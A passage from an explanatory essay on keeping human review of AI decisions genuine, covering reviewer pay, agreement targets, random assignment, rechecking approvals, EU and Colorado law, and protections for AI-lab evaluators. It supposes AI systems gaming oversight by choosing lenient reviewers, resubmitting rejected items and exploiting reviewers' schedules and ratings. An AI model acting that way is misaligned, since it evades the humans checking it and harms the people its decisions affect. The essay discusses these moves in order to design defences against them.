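A ban on agreement targets would stop the AI system from shaping reviewers' incentives through their performance metrics. The insurer would lose an easy way to spot reviewers who override too freely, so it would have to recheck some of the reviewers' decisions. Managers could get around the ban by keeping an informal list of frequent overriders and raising it in appraisals. The insurer could test for this by comparing the appraisals of reviewers who are equally accurate but override at different rates. If the frequent overriders get worse appraisals, the target still exists in practice.

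To close the pay channel, the insurer would have to make pay independent of how many recommendations a reviewer approves. It could keep spending an average of €300 a month per reviewer and copy the proportions used in Gujarat, which would give €350 to the most accurate half, €267 to the next quarter and €233 to the rest. It would measure accuracy on files whose correct outcome it knew, some with planted errors and some without. It would need the files without errors because otherwise a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would get a perfect score.

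With 40 files of each kind, Marta would spend about 13 hours a month on the test. Paying by rank also gives reviewers a reason to keep useful knowledge from each other. A bonus for reaching a fixed score avoids that, but makes the insurer's costs harder to predict.

Paying reviewers more without checking their work would probably do little. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

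For doctors, the equivalent rule is a fixed salary. The clinic would lose a way to encourage doctors to see more patients and might replace it with another kind of pressure, such as a monthly table comparing doctors' billing.

### Who reviews, and how much

Random assignment matters most where someone can choose a lenient reviewer. A developer who chooses her own code reviewer has a reason to pick a colleague who approves quickly, and an AI agent that can request a reviewer could learn to do the same. Random assignment would change little in Marta's department, because every reviewer there has the same bonus.

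Random assignment wastes expertise if the person who knows a program best no longer reviews changes to it. A deployer can reduce this loss by choosing at random from a small group of qualified reviewers. The likely way for an AI system to get around random assignment is to withdraw a rejected item and resubmit it. If half the reviewers are lenient and each submission is assigned at random, three attempts give an 87.5 per cent chance of reaching a lenient one. A resubmitted item should go back to the first reviewer, or the new reviewer should see the first reviewer's objections.

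Caps on queue length address the workload channel, but they should limit review time rather than the number of files. Suppose the insurer limits Marta to 40 files a day, which take 400 minutes at ten minutes each. If the AI system starts attaching more material and each file takes 12 minutes, the same 40 files need 480 minutes. A limit of 400 minutes would cut her queue to 33 files. The insurer would have to time a sample of careful reviews regularly, and either hire more staff or let more claims through without review.

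An employer can evade even a limit set in minutes by giving reviewers other duties and expecting them to fit the checking in between. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Of those who used several AI systems, 59 per cent said that delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24 per cent said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals. Employers that want careful review need to count it as part of reviewers' output.

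### Rechecking approvals as well as overrides

Many employers check only overrides, because overrides interrupt the process. This gives reviewers a strong reason to approve. Suppose the insurer rechecks every override but only one approval in 20, and each mistake it finds costs Marta €50. A wrong override then costs her €50, while a wrong approval costs her €2.50 on average. If she cared only about money, she would override only when she thought the AI was more than 95 per cent likely to be wrong.

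| Overrides rechecked | Approvals rechecked | She overrides when the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 20 | 95% |
| All | 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 50% |

Equal rates remove the bias even when both are low. Rechecking one file in 20 of each kind takes less than seven hours a month per reviewer, but gives her a weaker reason to be careful than rechecking one in five. The rule also reduces the blame attached to overriding, because the insurer's records will contain mistakes of both kinds.

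The second reader could undermine the rule by agreeing with whatever the first one decided. To prevent this, the insurer can hide Marta's decision and the AI's recommendation from the second reader, and choose someone who does not depend on Marta's goodwill. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did not depend on the auditors' goodwill because they were not competing for the auditors' work.

### What the AI system can see

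To guard against selected and planned influence, the insurer could hide reviewers' ratings, targets and schedules from the AI system. The system could then no longer send difficult files to reviewers who were rested or specialized in them, but a separate program could, as long as nobody trained it to raise approvals.

The timing of replies can reveal the same information, so the insurer could also remove names from its decisions, hold them for a week and pass them to the supplier in random order. This would slow the supplier's improvements to its model, and a company that retrains its model several times a day might refuse. Staff could also accidentally defeat the rule by connecting an AI agent to a shared calendar or a mailbox that contains appraisals.

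No experiment has shown which of the six rules matters most. A deployer that cannot afford them all could sensibly start by dropping the agreement target, which costs almost nothing. Rechecking approvals should probably come next, since the other rules are easy to evade if nobody ever finds a bad approval. Auditors' fees in Gujarat nearly doubled, mainly because the auditors had previously charged for work they did not do. A deployer whose reviewers approve files without reading them should expect its costs to rise for the same reason.

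### European law

Employers that profit from wrongful approvals may not adopt such rules voluntarily. The European law that comes closest to requiring one of them is the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies that organize work through an app, such as food delivery and ride services. Under Article 10, these companies must employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions about workers. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and the companies may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

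If Marta did similar work for a delivery company, she could argue that losing €300 for correct overrides was bad treatment for doing her job. The company might reply that the bonus rewards high agreement and that withholding it punishes nobody. The Directive does not mention bonuses, so courts would have to decide. The company could also give reviewers a queue so long that they have no time to override anything, unless a court finds that this breaches the duty to employ enough people.

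EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, an overseer generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private employer.

The AI Act covers more industries but gives reviewers less protection. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions pay, targets or dismissal. An employer that grades its reviewers on how often they agree with the system could satisfy both articles on paper, as it could Medicare's rule on algorithms.

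Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Marta would probably gain nothing even then, because she reviews home-insurance claims and the list's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

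### Colorado's test of real review

Colorado has gone furthest in asking employers to show that human review happened. The state replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance.

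The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. As Staney reports, Rule 6.2 presumes that a ranking, score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
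- had the authority and expertise to reach an independent conclusion.

Evidence that the employer has departed from the AI's output also counts. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, examines their work and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting the review, whereas a manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot rebut it.

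This makes an employer's workload records important. If its logs showed 15 seconds per applicant, the employer would struggle to argue that a recruiter had enough time, and a 95 per cent agreement target would cast doubt on her authority to disagree. An employer that wants to rebut the presumption therefore has a reason to drop such targets and shorten its queues. But it could also fake disagreement by having recruiters override a few rankings that don't affect who gets the job.

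If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review. According to the law firm Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the AI's output. The employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review. The adopted rules bar AI from assisting with the review.

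The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required employers to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from steering by upper management. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The draft did not define steering, so it was unclear whether a bonus for agreement would count.

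The Colorado Department of Law has proposed a record-keeping rule that might help reviewers more than its drafters intended. Employers would have to keep the times of each review, the evidence available and a written justification, whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output. Marta currently has to write a justification only when she overrides, which takes her an extra fifteen minutes. If she had to justify approvals too, she would no longer save that time by agreeing. The benefit would disappear if the software filled in the reasons for approving and left her to write the reasons for overriding.

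The draft's examples include a home-insurance claim that an AI system refuses by itself, so a customer in Colorado might get a review that the EU's AI Act would not provide. But there are several ways around the law. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly exempts tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, draft or present information for human review. A supplier could therefore replace a recommendation to refuse with a summary that leaves out the plumber's report, which could still lead Marta to refuse the claim.

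Employers also owe a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The employment law firm Littler suggests that an employer may be able to argue that a review isn't reasonable if a parallel human process would cost more than the tool is worth. The August draft put the burden of proof on the employer to limit this defence. It presumed that a review was reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

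Businesses have objected to the cost and the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber asked for the new duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The state offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. The complaint about costs is reasonable because careful review takes paid time, but an estimate would also have to include the cost of the wrong decisions that such review prevents.

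The law's effect is still uncertain. In early December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January, but apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law.

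### Evaluators inside AI developers

AI developers employ people to test whether their own models are dangerous. These evaluators review a whole model, and a bad result may delay a product that their managers want to launch. They also often own shares in the company.

An evaluator's job can matter more to her than the share price. Suppose she holds shares worth $2 million and would forfeit half of them if the company dismissed her. If a critical report took 1 per cent off the share price, she would lose $20,000. A 2 per cent chance of dismissal would cost her the same amount on average, not counting lost salary. Limiting evaluators' shareholdings would therefore leave much of the pressure in place unless the company also made dismissal harder.

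California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects some of these employees. It covers people at frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

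If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard applies only to a narrow set of reports. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator's warning that a chatbot flattered its users would usually fall outside that definition, as would most doubts about whether a test was good enough.

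A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned a kind of communication that the law does not list. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

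The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

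Those accounts do not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff share with outsiders, since details of an unreleased model may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. To judge whether OpenAI applied its policy fairly, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed, and how the company had treated others who shared similar material. SB 53 does not protect a report made to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

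The dismissals could make other evaluators more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. If evaluators don't know which messages to an outside tester might get them fired, they have a reason to send fewer, including ones the policy permits. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance with its evaluators and outside testers on a written list of what they may share. It would have to update the list for each model, and it could defeat the purpose by making the list very short.

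A developer could also require that someone with no responsibility for product launches approve any dismissal of an evaluator. This would slow the removal of an evaluator who really had leaked secrets, so the developer would need to be able to suspend her access in the meantime. The rule would also have to cover reorganizations and refused promotions, because a manager who cannot dismiss an evaluator may still be able to move her to a team that never tests models before launch.
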